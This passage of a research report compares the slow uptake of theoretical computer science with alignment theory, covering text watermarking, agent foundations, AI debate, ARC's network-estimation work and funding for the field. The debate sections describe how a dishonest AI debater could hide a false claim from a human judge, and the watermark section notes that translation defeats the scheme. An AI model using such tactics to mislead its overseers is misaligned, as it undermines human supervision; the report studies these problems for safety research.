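One of the problems is to find the run of consecutive days with the largest total in a list of daily gains and losses. The obvious method, from 1977, tries every start and end and adds up the days between them, which takes about n³ steps for n days. By 1982 theorists had reduced this to about n steps. For a million days, on a machine doing a billion steps a second, the time falls from 32 years to a thousandth of a second.

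Few problems improved that much. Just under half improved little or not at all, while 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year on average, usually because a polynomial algorithm replaced an exponential one. Sherry and Thompson also compared each problem's average yearly improvement with that of computer hardware.

| Input size | Median improvement per year | Problems that improved faster than hardware |
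|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

These percentages ignore constant factors, so galactic algorithms could have inflated them. Sherry and Thompson checked this by counting steps for the 65 percent of problems where they could, and found nearly the same improvements. The check is less reassuring about the other 35 percent, because complicated algorithms tend to have larger constants and steps that are harder to count. Sherry and Thompson give matrix multiplication as an example.

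Sometimes theorists made no improvement because the first algorithm was already the best possible. Rome, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory*, cite earlier research that found 64 percent of the surveyed algorithms to be optimal. Li, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress*, put the share at around half. For a large part of the sample, then, theorists had found the best possible algorithm, at least among exact algorithms judged by their worst case.

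Theorists had paid less attention to memory than to running time. Rome and colleagues examined 118 problems, the original set plus five more, and found that nearly 80 percent had seen no asymptotic improvement in memory use. Only 14 percent of the papers that introduced an algorithm had analysed its memory use. Yet reading and writing memory often takes more time and energy than arithmetic, which is one reason Strassen's matrix multiplication method saves less time on moderately sized matrices than its operation count suggests. For many problems, theorists were reducing the number of operations when memory was what slowed programs down.

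Approximation helped with some problems that have no fast exact algorithm. Finding the shortest tour through 85,900 points took 136 years of processor time across many machines. Li and colleagues note that an approximate method can handle up to 100,000 points in minutes and guarantees a tour at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest. Between a quarter and a third of the intractable problems in their survey have a polynomial-time approximation, but only about 20 percent of all 118 problems benefited from approximation. About 15 percent of the approximation algorithms can have errors above a factor of ten, or an added ten units, on large inputs, which is often too much to be useful.

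All three surveys measure progress in theory, which can overstate or understate progress in practice. They count a matrix multiplication method that nobody has ever run as an improvement, but they would not count clause learning, because its worst case is still exponential. The surveys also take their problems from textbooks, so they leave out problems that textbook writers thought unimportant.

### A count of prize papers

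To estimate how often people use theory, we need a list of papers chosen for reasons other than practical use, such as the winners of the Gödel Prize. Two associations of theorists, the European EATCS and the American ACM SIGACT, award it every year for outstanding papers in theoretical computer science. ACM SIGACT's *Gödel Prize* lists the winners since 1993.

The Gödel Prize committee usually decides before anyone can know whether a result will be useful. ACM SIGACT's rules for the 2017 prize excluded any paper whose main results had appeared before January 2004. The committee also doesn't require a practical application. Two papers on interactive proofs, including the one that defined zero knowledge, shared the 1993 prize, and the citation in EATCS's *Gödel Prize* praises their contributions to complexity theory.

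The following count was made for this report. It covers the 24 awards from 1993 to 2016, so that each has had at least ten years to show results. An award shared by several papers counts once, under the paper with the most use. The awards are classified by the rule below.

- **Used:** people outside the research group rely on a product, service or engineering tool that runs the paper's method or meets its definition.
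- **Used indirectly:** no such system exists, but the result made engineers build something different, or they use a later method derived from it.
- **Unused:** everything else, including results that explained a practice without changing it.

| Classification | Awards | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Used | Zero-knowledge proofs (1993), automata for temporal logic (2000), AdaBoost (2003), encryption from pairings (2013), combining ranked lists (2014) | 5 |
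| Used indirectly | Shor's quantum algorithm (1999), the PCP theorem (2001), statistics of data streams (2005), algorithmic game theory (2012), separation logic for parallel programs (2016) | 5 |
| Unused | Limits of shallow circuits (1994), nondeterministic memory (1995), approximate counting by random walks (1996), knowledge in distributed systems (1997), the power of counting (1998), equivalence of pushdown automata (2002), topology of distributed computing (2004), testing for primes (2006), barriers to circuit proofs (2007), smoothed analysis (2008), exploring graphs with little memory (2009), approximate shortest tours (2010), limits of approximation (2011), fast solvers for graph equations (2015) | 14 |

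Three of the results that were put to use have not come up before. Moshe Vardi and Pierre Wolper showed how to turn a statement in temporal logic into an automaton that detects when a system violates it, and the model checker SPIN works this way. Dan Boneh and Matthew Franklin used pairings to let an email address serve as a public key, and a company sold encrypted email based on the idea. Ronald Fagin, Amnon Lotem and Moni Naor found a way to pick the best few items from several ranked lists without reading the lists to the end, which is useful in databases and search.

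Shor's algorithm is the clearest case of indirect use. Browsers changed their encryption because of it, although no machine has run it on a real key. The data-stream paper led to methods for estimating how often items occur in internet traffic without storing all the traffic.

The unused results include some of the most admired in the field. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena published the first polynomial-time method that always correctly determines whether a number is prime. Programs that generate RSA keys still use older randomised tests, which are much faster and have a negligible chance of error. Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell showed how to find, in polynomial time, tours as close to the shortest as anyone wants, but route planners use simpler methods without this guarantee.

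So people use 5 of the 24 directly (21 percent) and 10 directly or indirectly (42 percent). A few classifications are debatable. The evidence for wide use of the ranked-list method is thinner than for AdaBoost, and the influence of algorithmic game theory on real auctions is hard to separate from that of economics. But one could also move the data-stream paper up to "used", and random walks and graph equations up to "used indirectly". Depending on these choices, people use 4 to 6 directly and 9 to 12 directly or indirectly.

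These shares are best treated as a rough upper bound for theory in general. The prize goes to about one paper in thousands, and an ordinary paper probably has less influence. But the committee rewards depth, and a modest, handy algorithm may be more likely to be used than a deep theorem. Moving the cut-off to include the next two awards, which went to differential privacy and learning with errors, would raise the share to 7 of 26, or 27 percent, because people use both directly.

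The count also shows that the patent measure is generous. Other researchers cite nearly all of these papers heavily, so most of the papers probably connect to some patent through a chain of citations, even though more than half are unused.

### Sixteen results in one table

The prize papers help show how often theory reaches practice. The cases in the earlier sections are better evidence of how long it takes, because their dates all follow the same rules. Sixteen results have at least a date for the first system.

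| Result | Published | First system | Wide use | Research lag | Adoption lag | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | 2006 | 2008 | 2016 | 2 | 8 | Guided |
| Interior-point linear programming | 1984 | 1988 | 1995 | 4 | 7 | Guided |
| Zero-knowledge identification and signatures | 1985 | 1990 | 2023 | 5 | 33 | Originated |
| Public-key encryption | 1976 | 1989 | 1995 | 13 | 6 | Originated |
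| Boosting | 1989 | 2002 | 2015 | 13 | 13 | Originated |
| Separation logic | 2001 | 2014 | 2015 | 13 | 1 | Guided |
| Polymorphic types | 1972 | 1985 | 2004 | 13 | 19 | Guided |
| Regular expressions | 1951 | 1966 | 1979 | 15 | 13 | Originated |
| Definition of secure encryption | 1982 | 1997 | 2018 | 15 | 21 | Guided |
| Model checking | 1981 | 1996 | 2005 | 15 | 9 | Originated |
| Learning with errors | 2005 | 2023 | 2024 | 18 | 1 | Originated |
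| Strassen's matrix multiplication | 1969 | 1990 | not yet | 21 | over 35 | Guided |
| Proofs of programs | 1967 | 1989 | 2017 | 22 | 28 | Originated |
| Linear types | 1987 | 2015 | 2025 | 28 | 10 | Guided |
| General zero-knowledge proofs | 1985 | 2016 | not yet | 31 | over 10 | Originated |
| Dependent types | 1968 | 2005 | 2026 | 37 | 21 | Originated |

The median research lag is 15 years. The median adoption lag is between 11.5 and 13 years, depending on when general zero-knowledge proofs come into wide use. The median time from publication to wide use is 30 years, and only five of the sixteen results took less than 20 years.

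Of the sixteen results, three had a first system within ten years of publication and eleven within twenty. Someone who judged them after ten years would therefore have dismissed most of them, including public-key encryption.

Choosing the dates took judgement, but the median research lag doesn't depend much on those choices. Five alternative dates from earlier sections would each shorten a research lag: Kleene's 1956 book, the secure telephone of 1987, Milner's type inference of 1978, Wadler's linear types of 1990 and the calculus of constructions of 1985. Using all five lowers the median only from 15 years to 14. The adoption lags are less certain, because "wide use" is harder to define.

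The average research lag of 16.6 years is close to Redwine and Riddle's 17, but this is partly a coincidence. They measured up to the point where a technology was ready to spread, which usually comes after the first outside users. Results that start as theorems therefore seem to take longer than the tools and practices in their sample.

All sixteen cases are successes of some kind, so the table can't show how likely success is. It has no row for knapsack encryption, for the ellipsoid method as a way to solve linear programs, or for multiplying whole numbers in n log n steps. It also leaves out results that explained an existing practice, such as smoothed analysis and the proofs about Rust, because they have no lag to measure. NP-completeness guided engineers, but nobody can say when they started using it.

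### What the fast cases had in common

Differential privacy, interior-point methods and zero-knowledge identification all had a working system within five years. In each case the first construction was efficient enough to run on the computers of the time.

Some slow results reached practice quickly once someone found an efficient version. Schapire's first boosting method was clumsy, but only seven years after AdaBoost, programmers could download a face detector based on it. Pinocchio came 28 years after general zero-knowledge proofs, and Zcash was using a version of it three years later. Much of a long lag can therefore be spent looking for a practical construction, which is itself theoretical work.

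Efficient methods were not always adopted quickly. Regular expressions were easy to process, but few people edited text on a computer before time-sharing systems arrived in the 1960s. The ring version of learning with errors was practical by about 2010 but took another thirteen years to reach a product that people relied on. Until NIST began choosing standards, few companies had a reason to replace encryption that worked.

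The three fast results also had customers with an urgent problem: the Census Bureau, companies with large linear programs to solve, and a satellite broadcaster. According to Locklear, Redwine and Riddle saw the same pattern and thought adoption was almost immediate when people already recognised a crucial need.

The role labels allow a rough test of this idea, because a result counts as "guided" only if engineers were already working on the problem. The median research lag is barely shorter for guided results (13 years) than for those that originated a practice (15 years). Engineers can be working on a problem without urgently needing a better solution. Millions of programs multiplied matrices before Strassen's method, but the existing method was good enough. Even when the problem was painful, adoption could be slow. C programmers had suffered from memory errors for years before 1987, yet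 linear types took 28 years to reach them, partly because the early versions ruled out too many valid programs.

How quickly a result reached practice seems to depend more on whether theorists and users agree on what the system should do than on whether the result had a precise definition. They agreed about division on a chip, but not about most office software, where program proofs made little progress. Nearly all sixteen results had a precise definition, so having one does not separate the fast results from the slow ones. Zero-knowledge identification and general zero-knowledge proofs even shared a definition, but their research lags were 5 and 31 years respectively.

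Damaging failures mostly affected adoption. The Pentium bug persuaded chip makers to invest in verification, although IBM was already developing its model checker. Vulnerabilities in Android gave Google a reason to use Rust. The prospect of a failure can be enough to prompt adoption, as it was when browsers switched to lattice-based cryptography. The main exception is Bleichenbacher's 1998 attack on RSA's old padding, which web servers kept using for about twenty years afterwards although a better padding was available.

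It also helped when the same people worked on the theory and the product. Karmarkar worked at an AT&T laboratory. John Abowd, a Cornell professor who worked with the Census Bureau, helped design its commuting map. The inventors of RSA founded a company to sell it, and O'Hearn and his colleagues joined Facebook along with their software. Pfleeger cites research that found technologies spread most often and most effectively through personal contact between developers and users. But AT&T researchers helped create Cyclone, which few people used, and Tony Hoare's move to Microsoft in 1999 did not make it routine to prove ordinary software correct.

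The two shortest adoption lags, one year each for lattice encryption in browsers and for Infer at Facebook, may instead have been short because a few managers could decide for everyone. The longest completed lag, 33 years for zero-knowledge signatures, was partly due to the patent on Schnorr's version.

We can't measure how much each of these factors contributed from sixteen hand-picked cases. The three fastest results all had an efficient construction, a customer with an urgent need, and close ties between researchers and users, and their speed may have depended on the combination. Hindsight also makes urgent need easier to recognise, since we already know the product sold. It affects judgements of the first construction's efficiency less, because a reader could usually have estimated that from the original paper. In 1986, a reader could have calculated that proving a large statement by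 colouring graphs would take millions of rounds, and that Fiat and Shamir's login would take about twenty.

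## What alignment theory has produced so far

Most alignment theory is less than fifteen years old, so it has had less time than the median case took to reach a first system. But we can already ask whether its first constructions are efficient enough to run and whether anyone needs them.

Companies test their AI systems during training and in evaluations they design. Alignment theorists want reasons to expect that a system that behaves well in these tests will also behave well in situations nobody can set up in advance, such as a long project in the real world. The nonprofit Resolution says one such reason could be an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that the chance of unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerable level if training time, data and similar quantities are large enough. Theorists have such guarantees for some algorithms that learn from rewards, but not for neural networks. As with galactic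 algorithms, the quantities required could be far too large to be practical.

Scott Aaronson spent two years working on alignment at OpenAI and now runs a theory group on it at the University of Texas. In his October 2025 talk *Theory and AI Alignment*, he said that progress had been "almost entirely empirical". Researchers had learned a lot by trying things and seeing what worked, but he feared that such methods could fail against a superintelligence. He had no systematic plan for theorists, only a collection of problems where theory had helped or might help.

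### A watermark for text

Aaronson's best-known contribution, a way for a company to mark its language model's text and recognise it later, reached practice fastest. He worked it out in 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

A language model gives each possible next word a probability and draws one at random. Aaronson replaced the random draw with a pseudorandom function, a cryptographic tool whose outputs look random to anyone without the secret key. The program uses the key and the last few words to compute a number r between 0 and 1 for each candidate word. It then picks the word with the largest r^(1/p), where p is the word's probability.

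Suppose "cat" has probability 0.75 and "dog" 0.25. If their numbers are 0.6 and 0.8, the scores are 0.51 and 0.41, and the program writes "cat". If the numbers are 0.3 and 0.9, the scores are 0.20 and 0.66, and it writes "dog". Over random draws of the numbers, the probability of writing "cat" is still exactly 0.75, so the watermark doesn't make the writing worse.

The winning words tend to have high numbers, and anyone with the key can recompute them. The numbers average 0.5 in ordinary text and 0.67 in text where the model always chose between two equally likely words. The average across a hundred words of ordinary text would exceed 0.6 in fewer than one in 3,000 documents. A word carries no signal if it was the only one possible.

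OpenAI never used the method, partly because it feared that customers would dislike watermarks and leave. Aaronson reports that Google uses something extremely similar in its Gemini models, as part of a labelling system called SynthID. Google announced this in May 2024, which gives a research lag of about two years, as short as that of differential privacy. Treating the announcement as the date of practical importance is generous, because Google has let few outsiders use the detector, and people can't rely on a watermark they can't check. The label is "originated", although it is unclear how much Google's designers took from Aaronson.

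Like Fiat and Shamir's login method, the watermarking scheme is precise and easy to test, and it needs little computation. A student can easily defeat it, though, by asking for an essay in French and putting it through a translation program. Aaronson would like to watermark the ideas themselves, but nobody has settled what that would mean. A watermark shows which system wrote a text, not whether the system does what people intend, so watermarking is alignment theory only in a loose sense.

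### Agent foundations

Agent foundations is the study of how an ideal reasoner would predict, decide and modify itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did much of the early work. In *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, explained that it hoped to turn the problem of building a benevolent AI from philosophy into mathematics and then into engineering, as others had done with causation. Philosophers had argued for centuries about how we learn what causes what. In the 1990s Judea Pearl and others showed mathematically that we can sometimes infer causes from observations without an experiment, and engineers then wrote software that does this in seconds.

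One part of alignment theory had already made some progress. Douglas Hofstadter had suggested that two people who reason alike should cooperate even if each could gain by cheating, since each can expect the other to reach the same conclusion. The mathematical version uses programs that can read each other's code. A program could cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but then one extra space in the other program's code would stop it from cooperating. Patrick LaVictoire and others at MIRI's workshops studied a more flexible program, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it.

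When two such programs meet, each one's decision seems to depend on the other's. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 resolves this circularity. If a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", the system can prove the statement itself. If the statement "both programs cooperate" has a proof, both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes the statement true. By Löb's theorem, the statement therefore has a proof, and the programs cooperate if they search long enough.

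Muehlhauser warned that people are much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics than at turning mathematics into engineering. His example was Solomonoff induction, a prediction method from the 1960s that considers every program that could have produced the data so far and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Muehlhauser thought, for what he called relatively subtle reasons, that the method didn't solve the problem of learning from experience, though some sophisticated thinkers said it did. One gap is that the method considers only worlds a computer could simulate, but no computer can run the method itself, so it can't consider a world that contains it.

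MIRI's best-known later result, logical induction (2016), assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved yet. No efficient betting strategy can win unlimited money against these probabilities while risking only a fixed amount. A computer can run this method in principle, but far too slowly to be useful.

Agent foundations counts as "unused" so far. Its researchers can check whether a proof is correct, but they have few ways to tell whether a definition leaves out something important. Pearl's work is also a success chosen in hindsight, and it had an advantage that MIRI lacked, because epidemiologists and economists already had data and wanted to know what caused what.

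### Debate

Debate is closer to use because it is a method for training AI systems. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed having two AI systems argue about a question whose answer is too hard for a person to check directly, with a human judge deciding who wins. The idea comes from interactive proofs, with the AI systems as provers and the human as verifier.

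Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with polynomial time can settle any problem that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, if two debaters with unlimited computing power argue over the answer and play perfectly. Suppose an answer depends on a million steps of reasoning. Debater A defends the answer and debater B disputes it. A states the result at the halfway point, and B says which half contains a mistake. They split that half in the same way, and after twenty rounds the judge has only one step to check.

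A second debater is useful when some steps of a computation are human judgements. Shamir's theorem IP = PSPACE covers the same problems with a single prover, but it requires the whole computation to be written as a formula. The sum-check method then gives the formula's variables values such as 10, even if they originally stood for no (0) or yes (1). Human judgements have no such formula, and nobody can say how a person would judge a case in which an earlier answer was 10. Competition between two debaters avoids this problem.

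A serious weakness of the 2018 theorem was that the honest debater might need exponential time. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates in which the honest side needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited time, and the judge needs only a fixed number of human judgements, however long the argument is. They also formalised one of their main theorems in Lean. But the debaters have to write out the entire argument, in enough detail that people could in principle check all of it.

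Without that requirement, a dishonest debater can hide a mistake where nobody can find it. Suppose A claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A divides the numbers up to its square root into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. B can learn from a quick test that the number is not prime, so one of A's claims must be false. But B would have to factor the number to find out which one. Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that arguments of this kind had come up in practice.

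*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules so that B gives each claim a probability instead of choosing one claim to attack. A must then point to a wrong probability and say whether it is too high or too low. In the example, B can give each range a 10 percent chance of containing the factor. A doesn't know where the factor is either, so A gains almost nothing by disputing these probabilities.

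This protects the judge from false arguments, but a true argument is only sure to win if it is stable, meaning that small errors in its parts can't change the conclusion much. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works. Overturning that majority takes errors in a quarter of the favourable studies, so if each study has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4 percent chance of being wrong, and the stability parameter is 4. For a proof with a hundred essential steps, the parameter is 100. If exactly one step is wrong, and it is equally likely to be any of them, each step has only a 1 percent chance of error but the proof always fails.

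The theorem also requires that, on almost every question, A knows the answers to all its own subclaims and the argument is stable. With a stability parameter of 4 and an argument with five levels of claims and subclaims, the theorem guarantees 95 percent accuracy from the trained system only if each condition fails on no more than about one question in 400,000. The bound on B's computation also contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. For ten subclaims, this factor is over a billion.

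As with loose reductions in cryptography, debate may work much better than the theorem guarantees, but trust in it would then have to rest on something other than the theorem. The main theorem's history also resembles that of OAEP, in that an earlier version was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of the present authors found and fixed the error.

Debate also assumes that the two systems are equally able and that one of them is truthful. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that a single prover is enough if changing a small share of the human judgements would not change the answer. When that share is 1 percent, the judge needs on the order of a hundred spot checks, however many judgements the full computation uses. Earlier work had shown that no such method can cover every computation, because a single wrong judgement may decide the outcome.

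All these theorems take human judgement as given. They can show that a short debate reaches the answer people would reach by checking everything, but not that people would be right to want that answer. Aaronson asks how anyone could state mathematically that an AI "will do what I want", and suggests that finding such a statement may be most of the problem.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which tries to predict what a neural network will do from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Such predictions could reveal dangerous behaviour too rare to appear in tests. They are possible only if surprising behaviour has an explanation that a computer can check. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns that assumption into a conjecture about circuits.

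The circuits have 3n input bits and 3n output bits and are reversible, meaning that no two inputs give the same output. The surprising property is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, about a thousand of them would give outputs ending in ten zeros, and the chance that none would is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

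The conjecture is that some polynomial-time program can check explanations of this property. The program reads a circuit and a proposed explanation, and it must meet two conditions.

1. For every circuit with the property, there is an explanation of polynomial length that the program accepts.
2. For 99 percent of random circuits, the program accepts no explanation.

The program may therefore wrongly accept a few circuits that lack the property. If it had to reject every circuit without it, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that every satisfiability problem without a solution has a short proof that none exists. Most theorists doubt this. Aaronson doubts even the weaker conjecture, and suspects that when a circuit or network has such a property, the reason may usually be impossible to find. ARC has said that a disproof might lead it to stop trying to explain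 networks in this way and change direction.

In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025), Aaronson and his student John Dunbar worked out when the conjecture makes sense for neural networks with random weights. It doesn't if a network gives nearly the same output for every input, because then it is no coincidence when all the outputs share some property. They found that this depends on the activation function, the rule each neuron applies to its total input. Outputs for different inputs become nearly independent exactly when this function averages zero over inputs from a standard bell curve and is not a straight line through zero.

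The most common activation function, ReLU, fails this test. It replaces negative numbers with zero, and its average output is about 0.4. If two inputs start out unrelated, the correlation between the network's responses to them rises to 0.32, 0.49 and 0.60 over three layers and keeps climbing towards 1. Subtracting the average from ReLU makes correlations fall instead, for example from 0.50 to 0.43 and then 0.36. The result applies to networks that are far wider than they are deep, and it settles how to ask ARC's question without answering it.

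### Predicting a network without running it

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted a more concrete goal, which *Competing with sampling* explains. ARC wants to estimate a network's average output by studying its weights, at least as accurately as one could by running the network on many random inputs with the same amount of computation. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Random testing would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one catastrophe. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately, using about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

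*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to estimate the average output of simple neural networks with random weights. Without running the network, the method calculates, layer by layer, the mean and spread of the neurons' activity, how the neurons vary together, and a series of smaller corrections. The paper proves that, for high accuracy, the method is faster than sampling by a factor that grows in proportion to the network's width. In tests with 256 neurons per layer, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth as many operations as sampling.

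The Alignment Research Center (ARC) paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that its method often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has optimised the code. More importantly, the method doesn't work on trained networks, where the corrections it ignores can become large. A public contest to improve the method also uses random networks and now offers more than $150,000 in prizes, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). ARC's work has no users yet, but it has a clear standard to beat in sampling, and agent foundations has no such standard.

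### Learning theory

PAC theory covers new examples from the same source as the training data, but Aaronson argues that alignment is a problem about examples from a different source. Any model that a reputable company releases will have behaved well in tests, but it may not keep doing so in situations unlike them. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that infinitely many rules fit the same training data but give different answers on other inputs. The rule a network learns depends on its design and training, and no theory yet predicts which rule that will be.

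The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory from the late 1990s. Standard statistical theory assumes that different parameters give different predictions, but in a neural network many settings of the weights do the same thing. Watanabe's learning coefficient, λ, measures how much the weights can vary around a solution while the error stays small. If the error is w², it stays below 0.0001 for w between −0.01 and 0.01, and λ is ½. If the error is w⁴, it stays below 0.0001 for w between −0.1 and 0.1, and λ is ¼. A lower λ means the weights can vary more, and in this sense the solution is simpler.

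An idealised learner that weighs all possible settings by how well they fit m examples favours, roughly, the type of solution with the lowest value of mL + λ ln m, where L is the average error per example and λ measures complexity. Suppose a simple solution has λ = 10, and a complicated one has λ = 100 but an average error 0.001 lower. With a million examples, the complicated solution's lower error subtracts 1,000 from its total relative to the simple one, but its greater complexity adds 1,243, so the learner favours the simple solution. With two million examples, the lower error subtracts 2,000 and the complexity adds only 1,306, so the learner favours the complicated one. The learner can therefore switch abruptly to a different kind of solution as it sees more data.

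Real networks learn by making small corrections rather than by weighing every possibility, so the formula is only a guide to what they do. Researchers at Timaeus, a nonprofit, estimate λ during training to look for such switches. UK AISI lists as an open question whether these measurements can predict changes in a model's honesty. Resolution, which Timaeus's founders helped start, thinks the theory may show when to intervene in training, but not what behaviour to aim for.

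Even a good guarantee about a system's average behavior may be too weak. Debate theorems and many results in learning theory allow a small share of errors. A system that acts correctly 99.99 percent of the time makes a hundred mistakes in a million actions, and one could be enough to cause a disaster. UK AISI asks whether theorists can limit what a system does when it makes a mistake.

### Compared with the historical cases

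| Line of work | Agreed definition? | Cheap construction? | Test of failure? | Buyer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarking | Yes, for choosing words | Yes | Yes | Google, but not OpenAI |
| Agent foundations | Only for parts of the problem | No | Rarely | No |
| Debate | Yes, if human judgement is the standard | Unproved at useful sizes | Partly, where the right answer is known | Likely, if it works |
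| ARC's estimates | Mostly | Only for random networks | Yes, comparison with sampling | Not yet |
| Singular learning theory | Yes, for λ | Yes, for rough estimates | Yes, if it predicts changes in advance | Not yet |

Debate most resembles general zero-knowledge proofs in the late 1980s, when theorists had a definition and a theorem but no efficient construction. Debate has the advantage that AI companies already need to supervise work that people can't check. But they may not need the theorem, since they could train systems to debate and see whether the answers improve.

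The 37 years that dependent types took to reach a first system are weak support for being patient with agent foundations. De Bruijn already knew what a correct proof was when he designed Automath, but nobody has a comparable account of a benevolent AI, and more time will not necessarily produce one. Singular learning theory looks more like smoothed analysis, which explained a method that engineers were already using. To be classed as "guided", it would have to predict something that developers don't already see in their tests.

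When Resolution launched in June 2026, it wrote that no nonprofit working on alignment theory had yet affected how deep learning works at the largest scale. It was arguing for a new and bigger nonprofit, so it had a reason to stress the others' lack of impact, but the evidence here supports its claim. The debate papers revised or published that July contain theorems and no trained systems, and ARC's contest still uses random networks. Timaeus has applied its theory to networks with billions of parameters, but these are much smaller than the leading companies' models. SynthID runs on a leading model, but Google is not a nonprofit, and a watermark only changes how an already trained model picks its words.

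## What the record implies for funding alignment theory

Alignment theory has very few users so far, but several funders put large sums into it in 2026. They can use the history of theoretical computer science to estimate how long a useful result takes to reach practice. That history is much weaker evidence about whether this particular work will produce a useful result.

### Who is betting on theory

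The largest bet is on Resolution, which has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, an American philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the organisation needs. Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent debate, founded Resolution with colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus. The founders don't think any single line of research is highly likely to succeed. They want to pursue many at once, automate much of the work with AI, and use partial results from one line to fill gaps in another.

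Coefficient Giving is in a hurry because it thinks AI may transform the world within a few years. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), this grant is its largest ever for AI safety. Its spending on technical AI safety and related work rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and should exceed $1 billion in 2026. It also approved an initial $10 million for the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman to start an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It made that decision 12 days after the first conversation.

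The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), in Cambridge, Massachusetts, relies most openly on the precedent of cryptography. Its founders are Shafi Goldwasser, who helped define secure encryption and zero knowledge, the cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan, and Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety team to start it. By RESI's account, people kept breaking and patching ad hoc ciphers until researchers wrote precise definitions of security and invented methods that met them. The founders want to do the same for superintelligence.

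The British government has also paid for theory. The AI Security Institute's alignment team ran the £30 million Alignment Project, according to Resolution. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backs the Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the theorists' task as designing languages in which people, and later AI systems, can model part of the world, state a safety specification, and check a proof that a controller meets it. Several of the theory projects have closed, which may only mean that they finished. The programme now aims to have fleets of AI agents verify critical computer systems and the machinery those systems control. That goal is closer to the areas where formal verification has already worked than to making a superintelligence safe.

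### Cheap research with lasting results

The traditional case for theory is that it costs little and its rare successes last. The National Research Council reports that the National Science Foundation spent $6.1 million on theoretical computer science in 1973 and $6.9 million in 1996, both in 1996 dollars. Prices have roughly doubled since then, so Resolution's grant would pay for about eleven years of such research at the 1996 rate. If spending stayed between those two figures, the foundation spent a little over $300 million in today's money over the 24 years. In that time researchers, some of them with the foundation's grants, produced public-key encryption, the definition of secure encryption, zero-knowledge proofs and boosting. These results could have made the spending very worthwhile for a funder even if hundreds of the other papers it paid for were forgotten.

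Alignment theory may not be as cheap as theory was in the 1970s. The foundation's figures understate the cost of that earlier work, because universities paid most of the professors' salaries. Resolution pays well above academic rates and plans to buy a great deal of AI computing. It may get more done as a result, but its backers can't cite the low cost of the earlier work as a reason to fund it.

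RESI's founders also point out that cryptographic inventions have withstood decades of attack and enormous increases in computing power. But the definitions have lasted better than the systems. Knapsack encryption was broken after four years, and American agencies now want some of the public-key cryptography in use to be replaced sooner. If alignment theorists produce something durable, it is more likely to be a definition than a particular training method.

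RESI's short account of the history also makes the change look quicker and tidier than it was. Key exchange and RSA came before the definition of secure encryption, which then took 36 years to reach the web. The precedent is good evidence that a definition can change a field, but not that it does so quickly. Cryptographers also had an easier start, because everyone could agree that an eavesdropper should learn nothing about a message. Nobody has an equally clear account of what it means for an AI system to do what people want.

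### Too slow for the deadline?

The sixteen dated results took a median of 15 years to reach a first system and 30 to reach wide use. On the face of it, theory is too slow to help Resolution, whose founders think they may have two or three years to affect how the leading companies build AI.

On its website, RESI begins its answer to the question "Is this approach fast enough?" with "It has to be", which is a reason to hurry but not to expect success. RESI then argues that a field can move quickly once the right people work on the right questions, as cryptographers did more than once. Cryptographers did prove theorems quickly, going from key exchange to zero-knowledge proofs in nine years, but it took another 31 years for a well-known product to use general zero-knowledge proofs.

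A better reply is that only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so a method from alignment theory would need few adopters and could spread as fast as lattice encryption did once browser makers chose it. Nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, either. The head of Coefficient Giving's AI safety work expects it soon but is uncertain, and thinks most of the work is worth doing even if powerful AI comes later.

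### When engineers get there first

A sceptic can reasonably expect that experiments will produce useful alignment methods and that theorists will explain them later. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, and Sadi Carnot published his theory of how efficient such engines can be in 1824. Deep learning seems to be following the same course. Engineers built large networks without PAC theory, just as they used the simplex method and satisfiability solvers long before anyone could explain why these worked. Meaningful guarantees for neural networks mostly cover compressed models, small adjustments or random weights.

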